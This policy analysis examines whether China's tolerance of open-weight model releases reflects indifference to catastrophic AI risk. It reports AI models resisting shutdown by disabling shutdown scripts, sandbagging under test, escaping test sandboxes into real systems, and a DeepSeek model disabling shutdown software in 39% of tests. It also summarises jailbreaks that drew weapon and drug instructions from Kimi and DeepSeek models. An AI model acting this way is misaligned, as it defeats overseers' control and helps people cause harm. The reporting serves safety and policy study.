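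A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has produced a rival draft, the Model Law. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reports that the second version added detail on open-source AI. A later version, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, proposes licences and a registry based on a negative list. Under such a list, an open-weight developer would normally need a licence only if the list covered its activities. Cheung and Wang stress that the Model Law is independent academic research, which neither the legislature nor the State Council (China's cabinet) commissioned.

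Cheung and Wang describe other scholars' proposals to directly limit open releases. At a round table convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested dividing open-source technology by sensitivity. Developers would only need to file basic technology with a regulator, while frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Core national-security technology would in principle stay closed. Huang Li would bar the release of weights that could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Huang's proposal is the closest of these to a rule against catastrophic misuse, but it remains a proposal in an academic article.

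China has moved slowly on AI legislation. In March 2026 the head of the national legislature's Standing Committee promised only more research on it, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). The State Council promised to "accelerate" comprehensive AI legislation in its plan for the year, translated in National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). But none of the fourteen draft laws the plan listed for submission to the legislature was an AI law.

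On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, again promised to speed up a "basic, comprehensive" AI law and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported his remarks and noted that China still had no dedicated national AI law. Life-cycle standards could cover a model before it becomes a public service, a stage the Interim Measures do not cover. But Wang also said the government would keep encouraging open AI development through 2030, according to a Vietnamese report, Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*. Three days later the Standing Committee ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization and adopted several new laws. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) mentions laws on corruption and Antarctica among them, but none on AI.

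### A deliberate exemption and a gap

The regulators exempted research in 2023 mainly to make developers' work easier. They were probably not judging whether near-frontier weights were safe to publish. DeepSeek's freedom to release R1 without a government test looks like a side effect of rules written for public services, and the missing entry in the export catalogue looks like another gap.

By the time Moonshot released K3, leaving this gap open was at least partly a choice. Officials had had eighteen months since R1 to extend the filing rules or propose a new entry in the catalogue. They had discussed limits with companies, and Xi had publicly encouraged open source. Slow legislation explains why China still had no AI law, but not why ministries had left their quicker tools unused.

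The difference matters because officials reveal little by permitting a release that they never considered. In the earlier example, where a concerned government would permit a release with a probability of only 0.2, the release lowered the probability of concern from 0.5 to about 0.17. That assumed that officials had considered it. If there was only a 30% chance that anyone with the power to block the release did so, the probability falls only to about 0.44. If the chance was 95%, it falls to about 0.20. (The 30% and 95% are guesses, but the first is plausible for R1 and the second for K3.)

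Without a specific regulation to cite, a ministry would still have found it awkward to stop K3. After 17 July, an official who pressured Moonshot would also have had to explain away a speech by Xi. China's top leaders faced neither obstacle and could have stopped K3 if they had thought it dangerous enough.

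## What Chinese official documents say about the dangers of open models

Beijing's tolerance of open models can show indifference to their dangers only if officials knew about those dangers. Chinese officials and the experts who work for them have written warnings about AI every year since 2024. By July 2026, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, these warnings covered the abuse of open models.

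### Three editions of a safety framework

The fullest source is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 writes under the guidance of the CAC. The first edition came out on 9 September 2024, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) by SESEC, a European standards office in China. The second followed on 15 September 2025. The third came out on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

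The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the third edition as guidance in a television interview reposted by 华侨网 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). He added that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies, so companies have some reason to follow it.

According to a summary by the Hong Kong news agency ET Net, the 2024 edition covered dangers including biased models, poisoned training data, crime and "information cocoons", in which people see only what already suits them. The committee also warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and could help attackers find and exploit software flaws automatically. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the committee did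 not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control.

In that edition the committee mainly encouraged open source, on the grounds that sharing technology would make the supply chain more secure. According to ET Net, the measures it recommended included labelling a model's outputs, building in safeguards and tracing what people finally use a system for. No open-weight developer can trace every final use. Taken strictly, the advice would therefore rule out open releases, but the committee is very unlikely to have meant that, since it also recommended open source.

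By 2025 the committee also saw open models as a source of danger. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis of the second edition, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern over the abuse of open-source models and over loss of control. The new edition again covered chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), it also introduced principles for grading risks.

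The committee now described a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, after which the system gathers resources, replicates itself and seeks power. It also added "preventing loss of control" to its governing principles. The Straits Times reports that a later commentary on the CAC's website explained this principle as a guard against threats to human survival and mentioned the possibility of "AI breaking loose".

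When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the committee had warned about weapons and cyberattacks in general but was still recommending open source. Moonshot released K3 ten months after the warning about open models.

### What the 2026 edition adds

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states directly that other people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can repair every copy at once. Western critics of open releases usually start with the same two points.

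The same paragraph has more complaints about closed models: the developer alone designs their safeguards, outsiders can't easily check the rules, users can't adjust them, and the safeguards are poor at telling one situation from another. The last complaint resembles what happened at Hugging Face, where American commercial models refused to help analyse an attack. A Chinese developer who read this paragraph would learn that both kinds of model have unreliable safeguards, and would find little reason to think that publishing weights is unusually reckless.

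TC260 discusses cyberattacks under a separate heading. It warns that attackers can now mount complex attacks by giving AI instructions in ordinary language, that they may build autonomous cyber weapons, and that defences based on fixed rules could fail. The committee also worries that an AI agent with a legitimate task could start an attack nobody asked for, and that in a serious case this might cause a large incident without warning. These passages apply to both open and closed models.

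The preface goes further than most government writing on AI. In it, the committee describes models that have begun to improve themselves at an accelerating pace, and asks whether people will be able to foresee and control the technology's speed and direction. The committee wants research into shared rules for catastrophic risks, and prompt action against risks to human survival. It also calls innovation the "first priority" on the same page.

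On chemical weapons, there is also a higher-level document, a central government white paper that discussed the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses. The research group Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, thought this was the first policy document issued directly by the central government to do so. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention dangers from AI. Concordia suggested that the government may simply have wanted to highlight its role in an international workshop on AI and chemical safety, since other Chinese bodies had already raised the biological and nuclear risks.

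### Do the drafters warn of models that resist shutdown?

Some press reports have made a stronger claim about the third edition. The Bulgarian news site Actualno wrote that the edition officially warned, for the first time, that the most powerful models can evade their safeguards and resist being switched off. The Chinese text supports most of this claim, but three points need correcting.

TC260 warns that a model may break rules to complete a task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass protections, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A separate box gives examples of some models that refused to stop when a user told them to, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script to keep working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.

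However, the committee attributes these examples to "individual models", not to the most powerful ones as a class. It also cites industry reports for them, so it was passing on other people's findings, not announcing the results of Chinese government tests.

The claim that this was the first official warning is also too strong. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes (isolated test environments), get around safety limits and attack real systems outside. She did so on 1 September, two weeks before the 2026 edition appeared. The 2024 and 2025 editions also described AI competing with people for control. The 2026 edition differs in describing some of this behaviour as having already happened.

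One of its examples concerns models that broke out of a test to raise their scores and then entered real external systems. It names no company, but the description closely fits the closed OpenAI model that got into Hugging Face. Chinese open models can behave similarly. Anyone could already download K3 when, according to The Straits Times, it bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

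### Could the framework have delayed a release?

A lab could have ignored all three editions and published its weights without breaking any law. Moonshot released K3 seven weeks before the third edition came out, so the relevant guidance was the 2025 text.

A cautious developer could still have found reasons to wait. If it took seriously the point that others can remove a model's safeguards, it would retrain a copy before publishing to see how easily the refusals disappear and what the model can do without them. That might take weeks. It would then have to decide how much danger is too much, and TC260's statement of principles offers only a rough guide. TC260 proposes grading risks by factors such as where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, and matching the response to the grade. This method is sensible, but it includes no instruction to withhold a model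 that has a certain capability.

The third edition also covers open models after publication. In the interview with Wen, the presenter said it sets out prohibited acts for people who download and use them. Such rules might deter a company in China but would do little to stop a criminal abroad who has his own copy. They also put the duty on the user, after the developer has already made the irreversible decision to publish.

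China may also introduce rules on releasing open models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that China's standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release open models and how others reuse them. It adds that the planning ministry, the NDRC, has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems. The effect of a release standard would depend on whether it is mandatory and whether it requires tests of dangerous capabilities. A standard that covered only licences and documentation would not reduce the main danger.

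Guidance can become binding rules, as the case of AI agents shows. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk and required developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. Outlook India reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. No comparable policy or standard yet applies to publishing model weights.

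State media have discussed the missing step, testing before release, more openly than the framework's statement of principles does. HK01's *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見* (2026) republished an essay in which an account run by the state broadcaster defended Chinese open models against Western criticism. The account also argued that supporting openness does not mean spreading every capability without conditions. It proposed that developers assess dangerous capabilities before a release and that some frontier capabilities be only partly open. The essay isn't policy, but it shows that the idea of pre-release testing was acceptable in official media that summer.

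### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi's call to encourage open source is part of one sentence in his 17 July speech to the World AI Conference, which made four recommendations to other countries. People have quoted the call as if it settled the matter.

Xi's first recommendation was openness and innovation. In the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he urged countries to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". His second was to strengthen awareness of risk, and he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and keep AI "always under human control". He also told countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, a fairly obvious criticism of the United States. The other two recommendations dealt with cultural diversity and global governance.

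Near the end of the speech, Xi quoted an old saying that a wise man adapts to changes, then said that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the first two recommendations but omits this passage, which contains the strongest warning in the speech.

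In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) treats the speech's line on open source as a restatement of existing policy. Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative contained a very similar line. Sheehan would have expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed to open releases, since open models are China's biggest selling point abroad and much of the speech was a pitch to foreign countries. He takes the saying about the wise man to mean that the plan could change if the technology does, though he allows that he may be reading too much into it.

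The phrase "open source and openness" is even older. Webster traces it to China's 2017 plan for AI, which was written before today's language models existed. He thinks the speech shows that the government wants both open models and control but has not decided how to balance them. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, came to a similar view in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments. She thought Xi wasn't ready to give up open source, but she expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

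Homeland Security Newswire's article describes Xi as having encouraged open source "without conditions". This is accurate for the sentence on open source but a poor description of the speech, because Xi turned to malicious use and human control in the next paragraph.

### What "control" means

Translation affects how alarming the speech sounds. In the official English, governments "constantly" refine their measures against loss of control. Sheehan gives a more literal translation, made with the AI model Claude, which says that the faster AI develops, the more promptly those measures must improve. The official version loses some of the original's link between urgency and the speed of progress.

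The problem of translating *anquan* recurs here. In the official translation, one of Xi's questions to his audience was how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions. *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, uses "safety" instead.

"Control" is harder to interpret because Chinese officials have used the word for several different worries. Sheehan explains that in the 2010s, "controllable" AI loosely meant that the Chinese state had control over the technology and its supply. Explicit language about humanity losing control appeared in the early 2020s. He believes the formula that AI must always remain under human control comes from ethical norms that a government advisory committee published in 2021. More recently, officials have also used "loss of control" for industrial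 systems that go wrong, such as AI-run machinery in a factory.

The speech also mentions an emergency response system for AI, which isn't necessarily a plan for a runaway model. Sheehan notes that China's first technical document on emergencies in generative AI dealt mainly with harmful content.

Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, thinks Xi probably did mean AI systems misbehaving in this speech. In DigiChina's collection, she calls it his first known AI-specific reference to loss of control. In January he had given the Politburo a similar warning about future technologies in general. But she doubts that China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. A day before the speech, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal had published an essay on keeping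 AI a tool. As she reads it, the essay's idea of human control includes preserving human judgement and power.

Xi's closing line probably covers all of these meanings, including the one that people worried about catastrophe have in mind, so it is reasonable to count it as evidence that he knows of the danger. But it doesn't show what he thinks of open weights, which he didn't mention in that passage.

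### Belief and display

Much of this writing was useful to Beijing abroad, whether or not its authors believed it. SESEC notes that the committee wrote the first edition of the framework to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which is foreign policy. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited the third edition the day after it appeared, when journalists asked him about American researchers' warnings.

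In the same week, Chinese state newspapers dismissed American executives' calls for a slowdown. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a China Daily editorial that called the proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. These reactions show how readily officials and state media use AI risk in their competition with the United States. Beijing's own warnings may still be sincere, since a government can fear a technology and also distrust a rival's proposal for slowing it.

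Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writes in DigiChina's collection that officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant matter while Chinese models lagged. As the models approached the frontier, she suggests, the danger became more immediate and China also gained more from appearing responsible. She leaves open whether the change in attitude is strategic or opportunistic.

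The framework can't count as independent confirmation that Xi's warning was sincere, because it borrows from his speech. The third edition opens with wording copied from the Chinese text of the speech, and its principles repeat his language about early warning, malicious use and human control. Sheehan had predicted that people throughout the Chinese system would attach Xi's words to their own projects. The copying does show which of his words the committee found useful. The framework's preface and principles take up the passage on risk but leave out the call to encourage open source.

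Even an insincere warning would be evidence of what officials knew, because somebody had to understand the danger to describe it. The passage on open models also makes poor propaganda, since China promotes these models around the world and the admission that nobody can repair every copy gives its critics something to quote. The longer list of complaints about closed models softens this, and elsewhere in the chapter the committee lists foreign export controls as a risk to AI *anquan*. Still, the technical passages are better evidence of belief than anything Xi said in Shanghai.

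Reports of private conversations suggest the same. In July 2026 Sing Tao Headline's *中国据报拟收紧AI模型管控 忧技术被用于网络战及生物武器* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* account of talks between officials and Chinese labs. The officials reportedly feared that rivals or criminals could use freely shared technology for cyberwar or biological weapons, and eventually turn it against China. They also reportedly worried about giving away trade secrets. 聯合新聞網's *陸開源AI拓展海外市場 北京憂「數據投毒」等風險* summarises a *New York Times* report that also mentions hackers and terrorists who might do harm inside China, and models that get around censorship.

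These accounts rest on journalists' sources, and the officials may have had reasons to tell labs they were worried. If the accounts are right, some officials feared catastrophic misuse before Moonshot published K3, and they most feared an attack on China.

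## The argument that tolerance shows indifference to catastrophic risk

People who think Beijing cares little about AI catastrophe can accept that Chinese officials wrote these warnings. They argue that the releases continued anyway, and that Moonshot published Kimi K3 without having to pass a government test for cyber or biological risks. On this view the warnings make Beijing look worse, because officials who understood the danger can't say they didn't know about it.

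### Who holds this view

Few people make the full argument that China's tolerance of open-weight releases shows indifference to catastrophic risk. Shakeel Hashim came close in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek had released its v3.2 model without publishing safety tests, and Hashim thought this cast doubt on whether China takes AI safety seriously. He acknowledged that the company might have tested the model privately, and that v3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* is harsher about the industry, accusing Chinese companies of "much worse safety practices" than American ones and warning that releasing weights could spread dangerous capabilities to non-state groups.

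Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, written in late 2025, asks why a country "so fixated on AI regulation" trails on basic safeguards. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that US leaders will not believe the Chinese premier's speeches on safety while every leading Chinese developer has worse safety and transparency practices than Elon Musk's xAI.

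These complaints are mostly about companies. The Stanford study by Meinhardt and colleagues is more cautious, but it also concerns companies. It found "some evidence" that Chinese developers may focus less on AI safety than American ones, as quoted in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. A company's carelessness is evidence about its government only if the government could have made the company more careful and chose not to.

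American officials have mostly complained about unfair competition. According to Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, described Chinese distillation of American models as "stealing". A company could copy a rival's model and still test the result thoroughly for biological risks, so the accusation is little evidence of how Beijing regards catastrophic risk.

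### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei is the AI lab head most associated with alarm about Chinese models. He set out his position during a dispute after K3's launch, when reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

Twenty-five organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, objected on 24 July 2026 in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia hosts. The number of signatories later rose to 77, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI were among them.

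The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in an open model. They also warned that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

Amodei replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. In a post on Anthropic's website, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

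He disagreed with the letter mainly over whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and feared that in biology it would help attackers more. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while building a defence would take years even if all went well. He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to pass mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

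Amodei distrusts Beijing, but he does not argue that its tolerance of open-weight releases proves indifference to catastrophe. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He thinks open weights are irrelevant to this danger, since the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services. He also thinks China might join a global testing scheme, because preventing AI-made biological weapons is in its interest too. That proposal makes sense only if Beijing cares at least somewhat about such weapons.

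### A release that nobody can undo

Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published, so a government worried about catastrophic risk should act early, and Beijing had plenty of time to do so. Webster notes that observers had been predicting a Chinese crackdown on open models since January 2025, and it still had not come by August 2026.

Officials also cannot rely on safeguards inside the model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Peter Garraghan of the security company Mindgard says that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, which someone has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. A search for that term on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models.

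Mindgard also got around the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 without altering its weights. A researcher interfered with the instructions that govern the model's responses and got it to respond as if it were in an isolated test. The model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons such as sarin. The process took a week.

This shows how weak the safeguards were, but not how much the model would have helped a terrorist. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that abliteration doesn't make a model more capable. It only makes the model answer questions it would otherwise refuse, and developers may never have checked those answers for accuracy, so a fluent recipe can still be wrong.

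Even a worried government would need a danger threshold for acting. Hashim himself thought v3.2 was probably below that threshold, so early action could come long after the first open release.

By September 2026 that moment was closer. Willison (2026) cites a test in which Anthropic's security researchers gave several models 100 tasks that required exploiting flaws in software. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had at first offered only to selected organisations, did so in 6%. The earlier GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

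Someone with a copy of the model can keep retrying an attack that succeeds only 4% of the time. If attempts were independent, fifty of them would give about an 87% chance of at least one success. This overstates the danger of any particular attack, because real attempts aren't independent and the model may fail every time on a hard target. Still, a worried government had more reason to stop GLM-5.3 than any earlier Chinese model in the test. How much its release should count against Beijing depends on whether officials had a similar result beforehand. If they didn't, critics can ask why nobody had told Z.ai to run such a test.

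### Political censorship and dangerous capabilities

China controls political speech closely, so its lack of a weapons test looks like a choice. Jackson (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reports in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules* that the CAC has reviewed models by asking them about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping. A 2024 Chinese standard included guidance on answering questions about the country's political system and history, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

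Researchers at the China Media Project report in Lingua Sinica that they easily got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to explain how to make anthrax, fentanyl and napalm. They used a simple trick that people had been using on ChatGPT three years earlier. When they tried one of the prompts on OpenAI's service, OpenAI closed their accounts.

The Huawei model in Jackson's article shows what "safe" can mean in this system. Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained R1 to avoid toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to crime. They reported that the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, blocked nearly all of 14 common kinds of threat, but its success rate against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) was only a little over 40%. That level of protection would do little to stop someone determined to make a weapon.

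Chinese regulators' existing experience accounts for part of the contrast. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* explains that they built the AI registry to monitor public discourse and social stability. The CAC could adapt its keyword lists and test questions from years of policing the internet. To find out whether a model helps someone grow a pathogen, it would need biologists, sensitive test material and a way to measure how much the model adds to what a textbook provides. An agency with little experience of biological testing may test for politics first even if its officials worry about both.

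But a government that wanted such expertise could pay for it. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it describes as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not appear to have the structure needed to test frontier models at home. Some of the existing institutions it brings together can run tests, so China did not lack the skills entirely. Inexperience is therefore a weaker explanation for the gap in 2026 than it was in 2023.

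The contrast is also weaker for uploads than for chatbots. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu put political questions to four Chinese models both on Hugging Face and on their Chinese platforms, where CAC censorship applied more strictly. Labs can upload weights without a political test or a weapons test. The Communist Party does mind criticism, so the lack of a check on uploads can't by itself prove that it is unconcerned about biological weapons.

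A good reply is that a foreigner who uses a Chinese model to criticise the party is only a small threat to its rule, while a pathogen made abroad could reach China. Beijing might therefore exempt uploads from political tests, but a worried government would not exempt them from weapons tests. The reply is strongest if officials believed that the models could really help make a pathogen.

AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Someone who cared a great deal about the risk could still judge it unlikely. The same think tank found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse, so low probability is a poor explanation for Beijing's inaction on that risk.

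### SemiAnalysis's count of published tests

Hashim's complaint about unpublished tests covered one model, but in October 2026 SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, extended it to most of the industry after reviewing 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that only 31 of the models, or 3.6%, had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine, or 1.1%, had one at or before launch.

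According to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026), SemiAnalysis collected 741 product models and 116 research models, and recorded each one's release date, licence and whether its weights were available. It then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for results that included a figure or a substantive finding about matters such as harmful output, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model didn't count, and a flagship model's result didn't count for its smaller versions.

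That last rule is reasonable, since versions of a model can behave differently, but it lowers the percentage. A company that published thorough tests of its flagship but none of its nine smaller versions would score 10%. The count also includes closed models, and models from 2021 that were far too weak to help anyone build a weapon. So 3.6% is not the share of dangerous open-weight models that had safety tests. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies, because companies divide and name their versions differently.

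The same review found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This is a better finding because small or old models can't distort it and it concerns the dangers that matter most.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, so they probably disclose more about their strongest models. But their safety policies have "weak teeth", in the words of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and sometimes lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

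A developer may run tests without publishing them, as SemiAnalysis acknowledged. DeepSeek says that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* mentions an anonymous source who claims that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities before a release but doesn't disclose it. An anonymous claim is weak evidence, though it would explain why DeepSeek has said nothing about such tests.

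State-affiliated testers have also published results for only some of what they tested. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, released its first AI safety evaluations in April 2024. The tests covered topics such as "Appeal for power", but ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* found that a May 2025 update gave results only for hallucination, the tendency to invent facts. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* expressed doubt about the follow-through on this and two other Chinese benchmarks. CAICT later invited companies to register for a new round in June and July 2026 and promised to publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

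China also has safety researchers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites a Concordia AI database in which the monthly number of Chinese safety papers rose from a couple in 2023 to 50 or 60 by mid-2026. But outsiders lack safety results for the models that companies release.

The count therefore justifies criticizing how little the companies publish, but it is only indirect evidence about Beijing's concern. The government could have required them to publish their test results, but a concerned official might prefer to keep the results private, especially if they would show foreigners how to misuse a model. The government's tolerance fits the measured-risk reading if officials saw test results and judged the danger small, but critics are right to call it negligence if nobody tested the models.

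### The same inference applied to Washington

The US government has also permitted and encouraged open-weight releases. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had a section on promoting open models. CBS News notes that OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all offer open-weight models, and no federal law required those models to pass a biological or cyber test before release. If permitting releases without requiring such tests proves that the Chinese government is indifferent to catastrophic risk, then the US government must be indifferent too.

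Some safety advocates would accept that conclusion, but the argument then describes a weakness that both governments share and no longer gives Americans a special reason to distrust China. It also leaves out other reasons for avoiding compulsory tests. In August 2026 David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*). An official can oppose such a system because he thinks it would slow the industry, whatever he believes about pathogens.

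The best answer for those who think China's tolerance shows indifference is that the US government did intervene in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that OpenAI delayed a wider release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The White House was reportedly worried about cybersecurity, as it had been when it imposed export controls on Anthropic. Both companies' models were closed, so the government could still limit access after launch. Beijing let Z.ai publish the weights of GLM-5.3, which nobody can withdraw.

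This difference is real, and it counts against Beijing more than SemiAnalysis's percentage does. But it also shows how unreliable it can be to infer indifference from tolerance. Someone who judged Washington by its tolerance in 2025 would have called it indifferent and failed to predict that it would intervene a year later, by which time the models had become more dangerous.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers what Beijing might do when a Chinese lab builds a model like Claude Mythos. It might "let it rip" with minimal intervention, give ministries and trusted companies access first, or keep the model secret inside labs and government. If Beijing is indifferent to catastrophic risk, we would expect it to choose the first option. The release of GLM-5.3 fits that prediction, though the model came close to Mythos Preview on only one kind of task.

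### Who gains from calling Beijing indifferent

American companies that sell access to closed models have a commercial interest in making their cheaper Chinese rivals look dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic had warned US policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, according to a July 2026 Axios report cited by Tom's Hardware. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, described the timing of American calls to slow down as "very suspicious". She thinks the companies have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute also believes many of the safety worries are genuine, but says the companies "don't have huge moats" against cheaper rivals.

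According to the French technology site Clubic, Beijing made a similar but less sympathetic accusation around September, when it accused Anthropic of spreading alarm to push Chinese companies out of the AI race. Clubic doesn't name an official or quote a statement, but the accusation closely resembles the China Daily editorial against a slowdown.

Amodei denies that he wants to protect his business, and his position partly supports him. He opposed a ban on Chinese models even though it would have helped Anthropic, and his mandatory tests would also cover Anthropic's models. But tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back his Chinese competitors. A closed model would also probably pass the tests more easily if its developer could count monitoring and account bans as safeguards.

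The letter's signatories have their own interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Hugging Face distributes those models. OpenAI signed the letter within weeks of reports that it had been warning Washington about Chinese open-weight models, so a company's public position can differ from what it tells officials.

When a critic has a commercial motive, there is reason to check its claims against sources that don't share it. CAISI sells no models, though it belongs to a rival government. It found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American reference models. But the safeguards also seemed more resistant to jailbreaks than those of other Chinese open-weight models.

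Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, has no such allegiance. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 without funding from DeepSeek. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. The model did better than earlier V4 systems on several tests, including blackmail scenarios. These findings support some of the American criticism of Chinese developers, but a developer's weak safeguards are only indirect evidence of what its government cares about.

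## The argument that open release serves Chinese influence and industry

People who see Beijing's tolerance of open models as indifference to catastrophic risk rarely ask what China would have lost by stopping them. According to the strategic argument, it would have lost a lot, including foreign users, free engineering work and a way to weaken the American companies that sell closed models. Most of these benefits are real, but some claims about the influence they give Beijing go well beyond the evidence.

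### What a company gains by giving a model away

Suppose a Chinese start-up has trained a model slightly weaker than the best American ones. If it sold access only through an API, foreign customers would have to send their data to an unfamiliar company in China for a second-best product. If it also publishes the weights, they can run the model on their own servers and retrain it for their own work. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a congressional commission on China, cites control over sensitive data as one reason even major American companies use Chinese models.

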